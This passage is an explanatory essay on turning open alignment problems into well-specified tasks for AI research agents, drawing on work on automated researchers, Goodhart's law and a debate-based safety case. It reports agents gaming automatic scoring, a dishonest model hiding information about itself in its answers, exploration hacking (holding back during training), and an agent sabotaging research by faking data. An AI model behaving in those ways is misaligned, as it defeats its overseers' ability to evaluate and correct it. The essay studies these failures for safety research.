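# Specifying open alignment problems as tasks for AI research agents

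## What it means to specify an alignment problem for an AI agent

TIME defines alignment research as the work of making sure that AI systems behave as their creators intend. Much of it is ordinary experimental science. For example, a researcher might train a small language model in two different ways and count how often each version misleads its user. Other parts are closer to philosophy, such as working out what it would mean for a model to know something that it does not report. A group that wants to make progress on several such questions usually writes a research agenda, in which it lists the open questions, explains how they are related, and argues that answering them would make later AI systems safer.

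Specifying an alignment problem for an AI research agent means writing it down fully enough that the agent can work on it, and a third party can tell whether the agent succeeded, without consulting the person who posed it. The agent is a language model that can search the literature, write and run code, and train other models for hours or days at a stretch. In 2026, such an agent may read agendas that people would otherwise write for human colleagues, who can ask what a sentence meant and tend to notice when an answer fits the wording of a question but misses its point.

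Giving AI agents well-specified alignment problems can save scarce human time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so working on a well-specified problem leaves researchers less time for vaguer questions, where human judgement matters most. The danger is that writing the specification changes the problem. "Does this model care about the truth?" becomes "Does its score on these three tests go up?", and an agent can raise the score a lot without making the model care any more about the truth.

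### What an agent does, and how well

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train unwanted behaviours out of small language models. Each agent starts from a briefing that names the behaviour to fix, the tests that will score the result and the rules. It also reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what other agents have tried, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up its first choice as a short paper without results, and the system freezes the text so that nobody can change the rationale afterwards. A monitoring model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains the target model for about thirty minutes on one graphics processor and submits it to a separate evaluator for a score. It posts the outcome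 to a forum and begins a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has done. This repeats for up to 48 hours. The people who wrote the briefing decided beforehand what counts as success, and no step of the loop changes that.

How far agents get without help depends heavily on the kind of work. In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, writes that the same report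 put success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Agents do worse when the work requires invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts reached 15% of its gains. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of the 135 results passed an AI judge's check of research integrity and none met the full standard. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, studied 936 agents that spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies on a shared server, with people supplying the topics and budgets, and found that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new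 ideas.

### Leike's proposal and Ought's prize

The plan to give alignment research to AI was proposed before any agent could do it. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. He argued that people might never solve the whole problem unaided, but could succeed if they recognised good work when a machine produced it, since judging an idea is often easier than having one. He conceded that such a system would probably be good at machine-learning research in general, and so might also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. OpenAI took up the plan in 2023 with its Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the aim as building a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher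 that would then do the remaining alignment work.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on Leike's idea, thinks much of the difficulty lies in evaluation. If people can tell whether an AI is doing a task the way they want, they can use those judgments to train it, or at least improve it by trial and error. Otherwise, the AI may cheat the evaluation or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. A written test of success therefore matters for automating the task as well as for explaining it.

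Not everyone thought the plan coherent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, shared Leike's hope, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, held that any AI able to do alignment research of real consequence would already be dangerous. Ought, the organisation that was then developing the research assistant Elicit, suspected that the parties might have different tasks in mind when they said "alignment research", and in 2022 it offered a prize for concrete ones. It also noted that if 70% of alignment were easy to automate and 30% beyond help, the 30% would remain a bottleneck. (If those are shares of working time, even instant automation of the easy part makes the whole only about 3.3 times faster.)

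Ought offered a prize of $200 to $2,000 for each task it accepted. A submission had to state a context (who needs the help, and for what), an input type, an output type and, optionally, limits on the information the system could use, such as nothing from the web after a certain date. It also had to include 2 to 20 worked instances, each pairing an input with the output an ideal system would return. Ought paid more for extra instances, and for tasks that involved the hardest parts of alignment or helped alignment more than AI research in general.

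One of Ought's examples concerns Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that a human observer cannot see. The first input is a request for a new idea, and the sample output is a proposal to reward the model for answers that help another model predict further facts about the world. The next input is a question about how this could fail. The sample output is that a dishonest model could secretly encode information about its internal state in its answers to questions people cannot check, which would help the other model predict but tell the human nothing true.

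Ought could write these sample outputs because someone had already come up with both the idea and the objection. Its standard was an output roughly as good as the sample, but an open problem has no sample. Kim and colleagues faced the same problem in benchmarking research, so they had experts narrow the options to particular follow-up directions and list the criteria a scientist in the field would expect a result to meet. A specification of an open problem likewise needs a test to replace the sample answer that Ought used.

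### The fields of a task specification

The table lists seven fields, each filled in for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

| Field | What the writer puts there | Filled in for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The question or behaviour, in words that a stranger can apply | A small model (Qwen3.5-2B) gives up a true answer when the user states a false belief. Find a training method that makes it hold to the truth. |
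| Link to the larger concern | Why the answer matters | People will ask models about things they cannot check. A model that repeats their errors back to them gives no warning. |
| Success criterion | The test that decides whether an answer solves the task | The method closes more of the gap to a perfect score on three sycophancy tests than earlier methods, improves a further test that the agent never sees, and does not significantly lower scores for knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. |
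| Baselines | What existing methods achieve | The untrained model's score on each test, and the best score from a published method. |
| Permitted means and budget | What the agent may use, and how much | Any training method; one graphics processor, about 30 minutes per attempt, 48 hours in all. No data from the tests and no answers copied from a stronger model. |
| Known pitfalls | Ways to score well without solving the problem | A model that contradicts everybody, or hedges every answer. Submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Training data that imitate the tests. |
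| What a negative answer would mean | What to conclude if nothing works | Half an hour of training does not cure the habit in a model of this size. Larger models and longer training remain open. |

The template's statement, criterion, rules and most of its figures follow the task that Chen and colleagues set their agents, and the practice of showing a filled-in case follows Ought. Neither Ought's form nor the agents' briefing has a field for the larger concern or the meaning of failure, so the template's entries for those two are illustrations.

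The success criterion takes the most work. For each test, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the available improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 on a test, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. If the shares on three tests are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method cannot score well by improving results on two tests and neglecting the third.

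Even a careful criterion may require less than its author intended. In this study, "Do not make the model worse at other things" became a rule that rejects a method only when the model's 95% confidence interval on a capability test falls entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of around ten points can pass. Instruction-following fell under the winning method for all ten of the bad habits studied, and the paper states that its rule excludes a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

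### Proxies and what pressure does to them

The sycophancy tests are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a property that researchers care about but cannot measure directly. A whole experimental setup can also be a proxy. For example, Anthropic has used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors and a strong model to stand in for the smarter-than-human AI that humans may one day have to oversee.

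A baseline is the result of existing methods, which a new answer has to beat. A briefing on hallucination gives the untrained model's score on one test as 0.577, so an agent that scores 0.58 has achieved almost nothing. A held-out test is one that the researcher or agent does not see until the work is finished. For sycophancy, it consisted of conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false premise over several turns. A test stays held out only as long as nobody uses it to choose between answers. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods, so their final check was a separate audit in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios.

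Wen and colleagues describe a task as outcome-gradable when its result can be scored automatically, without anyone judging how the agent reached it. Reducing a sycophancy score is outcome-gradable, but explaining why sycophancy arises is not. (The related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks depends on whether experts agree about what makes an answer good.) Agents can game automatic scoring by raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, agents were supposed to train a strong model using a weak model's opinions on whether certain programs were correct. Some agents instead ran the programs to find out.

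An agent can game a measure without breaking any rule. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ought's first worked example shows how this happens. In the paper it discusses, a reward model learned to predict how highly people would rate a summary, and a second model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The reward model had been trained on a limited set of summaries, so it made errors on unfamiliar ones and scored some of them too highly. For example, if a certain word had appeared in only a few training summaries, all highly rated, the reward model might reward that word anywhere, and the second model would learn to use it all the time. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including summaries that the reward model overrates. In the paper, the summaries improved at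 first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

The more methods an agent tries, the more its best result is likely to overstate how well that method works, and agents try many. Chen and colleagues, whose agents scored roughly 150 methods for a typical bad habit, acknowledge that the best of so many noisy results looks better than it is, even when nobody has cheated.

### Fitting the task to the tool

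Ought attached a reservation to its own prize. Ideally, its authors wrote, one would develop the tasks and the automation together and adjust them quickly; tasks that people construct in isolation are likely to fit automation worse. They expected language models to take part in larger workflows, for example by helping to split a task into subtasks, rather than to turn the input into the output in one go. If models did badly on the collected tasks, therefore, this would count only a little against using AI for alignment research. (That is a statement of what a negative answer would mean, and Ought made it before anyone had an answer.)

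Part of the reservation is out of date. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps than when they organised the work themselves, so people no longer have to divide up the work for the model, at least on a task that returns a score after every attempt.

The advice to shape task and tool together has held up better. Chen and colleagues accepted a model for a given bad habit only if its starting score on every safety test was between 0.05 and 0.9. A model that scored lower might lack the ability being tested, and one that scored higher had too little room to improve. Each test also had to yield at least 25 gradable samples and finish within about half an hour, and the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting it. They excluded bad habits too new or too rare to have a test. They list these as an open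 problem, since without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve.

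## Sorting problems by how far they can be made precise

Chen and colleagues worked only on bad habits that already had a test, which leaves out much of alignment research. Before anyone writes specifications for the remaining problems, it helps to know which ones can be specified. Researchers have proposed at least four ways of sorting them. These schemes use different criteria, so the same problem can look ready for an agent under one and far from ready under another.

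### The four schemes

In 2024 Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

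Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute added a category because a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a program has found a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone could write down rules for recognising one. They define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Judgement can be flawed in this way even when the judges agree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an aether until experiments showed they were wrong. If people train an agent on flawed judgements, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they do not notice.

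Carlsmith sorts research by what can settle disagreements about its quality. In the first of his three domains, researchers try to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text or, he notes, its rate of sycophancy. The second resembles ordinary biology or physics. Researchers must also judge whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but further experiments, and sometimes mathematics, can correct them. The third is conceptual research, such as formalising concepts and writing safety cases, in which people think, argue and come to a view but never get to see the answer. A problem can leave this third domain. The first proposals for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, were conceptual when they appeared in 2018, but better models have since made some of them testable.

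Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, asks how soon AI will take over each kind of work. The answer depends on how cheaply someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work draws on. Africa finds that these properties cluster into four categories:

- A is specified execution, such as running a benchmark or proving a lemma when the strategy is clear.
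- B is open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- C is turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to write a test that one trusts.
- D is strategic judgement, such as weighing several kinds of evidence about whether a model is trustworthy.

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of category A within 6 to 12 months, but expected no step change in category C within 18 months.

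The forum essay *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* offers five considerations rather than categories: a problem's risk of empty progress, how much of the work agents can do in parallel, how easily the problem splits into short sub-problems, how quickly work on it advances the alignment of superhuman AI, and how legible it is to AI laboratories. Its example of empty progress is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A method that explained 40–60% of some behaviour gave interesting-looking results, but such results could be accurate and still miss what matters, which may only appear at 99% or beyond. The essay also distinguishes work that can be done in parallel from work that can be done quickly. Many people can build training environments at once, for example, but each environment takes a long time. On legibility,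 the essay argues that laboratories would be unlikely to give all their automated researchers to an obscure mathematical theory, even if it turned out to be the best route to alignment.

### Where the schemes part

The first three schemes sort six problems as follows. Carlsmith and Africa give some of these examples or similar ones; the other entries come from applying their definitions.

| Problem | Crisp or fuzzy, with the addition by Bowkis and colleagues | Carlsmith | Africa |
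|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Crisp | A number to raise | B for a new method |
| Reducing sycophancy | Crisp once the tests exist | A number to raise | A to run the tests, B to design them |
| Whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates | Partly crisp | Empirical science | B |
| Proving a stated conjecture | Crisp | Formal methods can check it | A if the strategy is clear, otherwise B |
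| Defining honesty as distinct from correctness | Fuzzy, probably hard to supervise | Conceptual | C |
| Whether the evidence supports deployment | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Conceptual | D |

The schemes match on the last two rows and differ most on mathematics. A proof is crisp however hard it is to find, but Africa's categories also depend on what AI can currently do, which changes quickly. In March 2026, Africa reported that the best model scored 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier.

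None of the three columns shows whether a solution would help with alignment. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, describes sycophancy as more of a test case for a general solution than a target in itself. Fixing one bad behavior but not a related one would be welcome, but might not be real progress. Marks still wants metrics, because without them newcomers do not know what to work on and nobody can tell which research directions are working. He proposes judging tools for inspecting models by how much they help an AI auditor on a standard set of test cases. In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agreed, but answered that a critic should then show what is wrong with the particular metric. Ryan Greenblatt did so, saying he feared that the test cases would differ too much from the kinds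 of misalignment that worry him most. Arguing about the particular metric seems right. A score can be easy to compute without tracking anything important, so a specification has to defend the claim that its own score tracks something important.

Researchers can also make a fuzzy task measurable, but doing so has drawbacks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% for preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence afterwards. It reached 77% on the final benchmark, which consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, give or take about ten points, so it may have done little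 better than guessing. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores makes the benchmark usable, but it removes the close calls, where a research group most needs good judgement. Models also score well by agreeing with the researchers, who may share a mistake.

Fuzzy tasks with known answers may be unrepresentative in other ways. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. His best guess is that the tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning helped little.

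### Six problems, four questions

Four questions capture most of what the schemes are after.

1. Can a program score an answer without anyone's opinion?
2. If people have to judge it, do they agree, and is there reason to think that they are right when they do?
3. If an answer passes, how much of the original worry does it remove?
4. If the verdict is wrong, can anyone find out before it does serious harm?

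The fourth comes from Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Griffin describes a trade-off: a researcher can observe the full effect of a decision, which is informative but may be catastrophic, or rely on safe early signs that may not track what matters. A petri-dish experiment harms nobody, but it may not show what the drug will do to a patient. (Parallel work, short sub-problems and legibility affect which problem to hand over first, but not how precise it can become.)

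In weak-to-strong training, where a weak model teaches a strong one in place of a human supervisor, a program can compute the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes. Leike counts this among the areas where progress has become measurable. Researchers can compare methods fairly, but only because they already have the right answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system. The value of the result also depends on whether a small model's errors resemble those of a person overseeing a smarter system, which the specification cannot establish. Leike offers a reason to accept these limits, writing that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that Anthropic chose this problem for its agents because progress on it would let them take on fuzzier ones.

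Less is lost when reducing sycophancy is turned into a precise task. A program can count how often a model gives up a true answer under pressure, and lowering that count is useful even if researchers learn nothing else from it. If the tests miss some form of flattery, users will often encounter it and the developer can try again. But the task leaves out the more general question, since researchers may learn little from a method that fixes sycophancy about why training produces such habits or how to deal with the next one.

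An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw the opposing debater cannot locate, so the judge cannot distinguish it from a sound one. To test whether such arguments arise, a researcher could give AI debaters questions with known answers, tell one of them to defend a wrong answer, and count how often the other fails to find the mistake. A clear case would show that the problem can arise under that debate protocol, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it can't, since the debaters might not be capable enough to produce one. Researchers would also have to judge whether the honest debater missed a flaw because the argument was obfuscated or through ordinary incompetence. Africa reports that work on debate at Google DeepMind went slowly despite strong teams and access to automation. The unforeseen obstacles included juries whose members' verdicts were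 too correlated and a need for benchmarks and datasets.

Once a problem is stated as a conjecture, a proof checker can accept or reject a proposed proof. This check is useful because Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the known failings of current models. But the conjecture can still miss the original problem if its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, they point out that existing protocols for debate and similar schemes assume that a single person can judge each small step correctly. A theorem with that assumption can be sound and still not apply to debates in which the judge makes mistakes.

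Trying to make honesty precise can replace it with a different problem, correctness. A model that sincerely repeats a common error is honest but incorrect, while one that says something true but believes it to be false is correct but dishonest. A benchmark that compares answers with the facts gives the first model the lower score, so an agent that improves the score is working on correctness. Contrasting cases like these can be stated precisely, and any definition of honesty must sort them properly. But the distinction depends on the notion of a model's belief, which cannot be made precise in the same way, and Baig and colleagues count attributing beliefs to models among the difficult parts of detecting deception. Training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests would not solve this because, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, such training is no better than the tests themselves.

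Judging whether a body of evidence supports deployment does worst on all four questions. An agent can check whether each experiment replicates, whether the report omits a failed test, and whether the stated probability follows from the stated premises. Deciding whether evidence that passes these checks is sufficient still takes judgement, partly because pieces of evidence that share an assumption can fail together. Deploying the system would test that judgement directly, but this is not an acceptable test if the system is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of judgement where the correct answer is available, for example on tasks that an expert can judge and a novice cannot, or on research projects completed after the agent's training data ends. A good record on such tasks would be some reason to trust an agent's verdict, but it would cover only problems that people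 had been able to solve.

### Judgement calls inside crisp tasks

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that crisp tasks are crisp throughout, as this sorting assumes. Their example is automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to make another model misbehave. Leike cites it as the way to measure progress on control, the effort to keep AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers. But the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the other model did and how to present the results. Small choices can spoil the experiment. For example, the agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A commenter on Leike's essay extends the point to long programming tasks, where a model makes dozens of such choices, too many for anyone to double-check.

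The objection is sound, but its importance depends on the result. If the red team finds a failure, a person can read the transcript and check whether the model did something harmful, and most of the choices that led there no longer matter. If the team finds nothing, the conclusion depends on all of those choices, because an agent that looked for the wrong behaviours would also have found nothing. "Find an input that makes this model leak the password" is therefore about as crisp as it looks, while "show that this model does not leak passwords" is much fuzzier, even if the same agent runs the same code for both.

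A specification can fix some of these choices in advance by listing the behaviours, supplying the environment and stating what counts as a violation. The author then makes these decisions instead of the agent and may also get them wrong, but a reviewer can read them in one place before the work begins.

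## Breaking an agenda into separate problems

Settling the details in advance works for a question as small as whether a model leaks passwords. Research agendas usually start from much larger questions that no single experiment or proof could settle, such as whether having AI systems argue against each other would make them honest. In its May 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to divide such questions.

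### Safety case sketches

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case sketch outlines such an argument for a system that nobody has built yet. Its writers start with the conclusion they want to reach and break it into claims that would together establish it. They keep dividing the claims until each one rests on something a researcher could supply, such as a proof or an experiment. They also list defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the evidence if true. Each piece of missing evidence becomes a research problem.

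The team then tries to restate each gap as a question for an established field, such as complexity theory or cognitive science, and to fund people in that field who have never worked on alignment. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the aim as statements precise enough for researchers to make many attempts at them in parallel. The method also links each problem to the larger concern, which neither Ought's form nor the agents' briefings did. Anyone who solves one of these problems can look up which claim the solution supports and what else still has to be true.

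### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The company sends the agent a question, lets it work for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, receives something like a research paper, and resets the datacentre. Each run would replace one or two weeks of human work. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

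The company can't just reward good papers, because its staff may not be able to tell which ones are good. It could instead train the agent by debate, rewarding whichever of two AI debaters convinces a human judge. A complete debate would branch into every possible argument and counterargument, too many for anyone to judge. The debaters instead follow a single branch, and the human judges only the small claim at the end of it. The hope is that one exchange between strong debaters shows who would have won the complete debate, much as one game of Go is evidence of which player is better.

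To call the agent safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

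The first claim fails if a debater holds back. Training reinforces only what a model tries, so a model could avoid being trained to use a good counterargument by never trying it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, Alice, and go on training her opponent, Bob, to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back (assuming that Bob isn't holding back either). With this framing, researchers don't have to define "scheming", only to find out whether the model is passing up reward. But it makes the first claim depend on the second, because a model that has found every way to earn reward will be honest only if honesty is what earns it.

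Experiments with people exposed a problem with the second claim. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and until recently UK AISI's chief scientist, described them on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but could not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which not even the dishonest debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

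Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, is designed to make this a losing strategy. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each step a 99% probability. If he treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right, so he has cast doubt on it without finding the flaw. But he could do the same to a sound argument of a hundred steps. An honest Alice therefore needs arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities, for instance because several independent pieces of evidence support them. Buhl and colleagues call this requirement stability. They could not say how to show that it holds, so they left that evidence box blank. When stability fails, the protocol returns no answer,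 which is safe but not very useful.

For the third claim, the company would go on holding debates about the agent's answers and actions after deployment, and retrain the model at regular intervals. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss would then be on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, $k$ is the number between one retraining and the next, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that debate training leaves behind. Per decision, the first term shrinks as $T$ grows, while the second stays at $\rho\varepsilon'$. Retraining can therefore correct drift but cannot remove the errors that debate misses. This is tolerable when $\rho$ is small. What to do when one error could be disastrous remains an open problem.

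The fourth claim concerns those remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as possible, and ask whether the agent could make enough of them in one run to sabotage a paper. Suppose a run has 200 actions, sabotage takes ten bad ones, and the error rate is 1%. If errors occur at random, the chance of ten or more in a run is below 1 in 10,000. But an agent that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes ten bad actions in the fifth has the same error rate. The company would therefore need to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that standard learning theory treats errors as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case a model can choose where they fall.

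### When the judges are wrong

One of these worries, systematic human error, became a stated question. Debate depends on people judging the final small claims correctly. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases will not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, single out one such bias as a challenge for this kind of oversight. Irving adds that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work, a bias that matters particularly for automated alignment research.

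A commenter on the agenda objected that some of its notions would expand to cover much of the alignment problem. Formalising a fuzzy notion is reasonable when it covers only part of the alignment problem and the researcher can take the rest for granted. But with a detailed enough model of human judgement, every error looks systematic, so specifying the errors to avoid comes close to specifying what people ought to conclude about everything. The commenter thought that nobody could formalise such notions before applying them, so they had to come from elsewhere, such as from concepts that AI systems learn.

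UK AISI's answer was to avoid describing the errors at all. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without assuming anything about which ones:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\,[\text{the human answer to } x \text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution over questions. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* turns the assumption into a rule of debate. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions whose total probability under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, he can overturn any 100 answers. Alice loses if her case rests on one answer, but she wins if it rests on a majority of 300 answers that all favour her, because Bob cannot overturn enough of them. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has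 an argument that survives any such set of errors.

Writing the rule down showed that the original worry hadn't specified which distribution of questions to use when measuring human error. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters choose the questions and might choose mostly from that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions debaters ask would avoid this problem, though people may be much less reliable on those.

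One reader doubted that anyone could measure $\varepsilon$, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people against. The reader also noted that the questions bearing on any one topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could overturn every answer that mattered. The reply offered two ways to choose $\varepsilon$. One is to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. The other is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second way would show how much error the method can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

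The answer does keep the problem from expanding into all of alignment. A theorist can study whether a protocol still works with an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors without knowing anything about human psychology. Whether real judges satisfy the assumption is a separate question for cognitive scientists, and the commenter's objection still applies to it.

### What became of the list

The May 2025 agenda ended with seven empirical and seven theoretical problems, many of which UK AISI said were "not concrete enough to work on yet". That summer it launched The Alignment Project, an international fund, which gave it a reason to improve the problems. The fund's list sorts problems by academic discipline. According to the launch post, some areas have much more detail than others, largely because UK AISI's own teams and their collaborators had worked on those.

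All seven theoretical problems reappear in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of the project's lists. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers some of the same gaps. The table compares the two stages.

| Problem in May 2025 | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Details of prover-estimator debate, whose proof was unpublished | Reduce how accurately the prover must estimate probabilities. Show that an exponential-time algorithm in the proof is necessary, or find a faster one. | Much sharper. A mathematician can check an answer. |
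| Exploration hacking | Find a protocol that prevents it and prove that it works. Detect whether training has stopped at a local minimum. | Sharper as theory. There is still no accepted test for a real model. |
| Systematic human error | Let the estimator block questions that exploit human bias. | Sharper, given the assumption about $\varepsilon$. |
| Drift in deployment | Keep the error rate at $\varepsilon$. Apply the training to candidate actions before the system chooses one. | Still broad. |
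| Honesty as distinct from correctness | Decide whether a proposed formal definition is useful. | There is now a first guess to attack. |

Problems with a published theorem behind them gained most, because a theorem has stated assumptions that someone can try to weaken. The obfuscated arguments problem came closest to being solved. The theorem for prover-estimator debate shows that the prover's claims are mostly correct in equilibrium if the argument is stable, the prover knows how to answer the claims correctly, and both debaters have access to the same heuristics. It is unknown whether these conditions hold in real debates, and Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was no good solution. It is also unclear how often the problem arises among AI debaters. Irving has said that most later experiments were too underpowered to detect it.

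The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 101 applicants were shortlisted, 60 won grants, and total funding was £27 million. The announcement describes three of the projects. One is Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, which is fairly close to the debate problems. Another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third tests a more predictable training algorithm. These are plans, so they do not yet show whether dividing the agenda helped anyone solve part of it.

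None of the theoretical problems was dropped, but the funding programme lapsed. UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August its *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year. By then, Irving, Pfau and others from the alignment team had founded a non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They plan to continue working on debate and to study whether practical training can reach the equilibria the theorems describe. They also want AI agents to do much of the work, and argue that theory helps because proofs and experiments screen out different kinds of false progress. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this first grant depends on hiring and computing needs.

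### Whether the parts add up

UK AISI describes most of its problems as modular, meaning that people can work on one without waiting for progress on the others. Suppose this work makes each of the four claims in the debate sketch 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. Dependence between them could move that figure, but only between 60% and 90%, so an argument in which every step has to hold is not very sensitive to hidden connections between the steps.

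Several pieces of evidence for the same claim are far more sensitive, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that overall judgements of safety will rest on such evidence. In their example, ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures, so the figures that follow are only an illustration.

Before any tests, say that there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A model that is not scheming would pass all ten studies, and a scheming one would pass any given study half the time. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to

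$$\frac{0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{1024}}{0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} + 0.8} \approx 0.024\%$$

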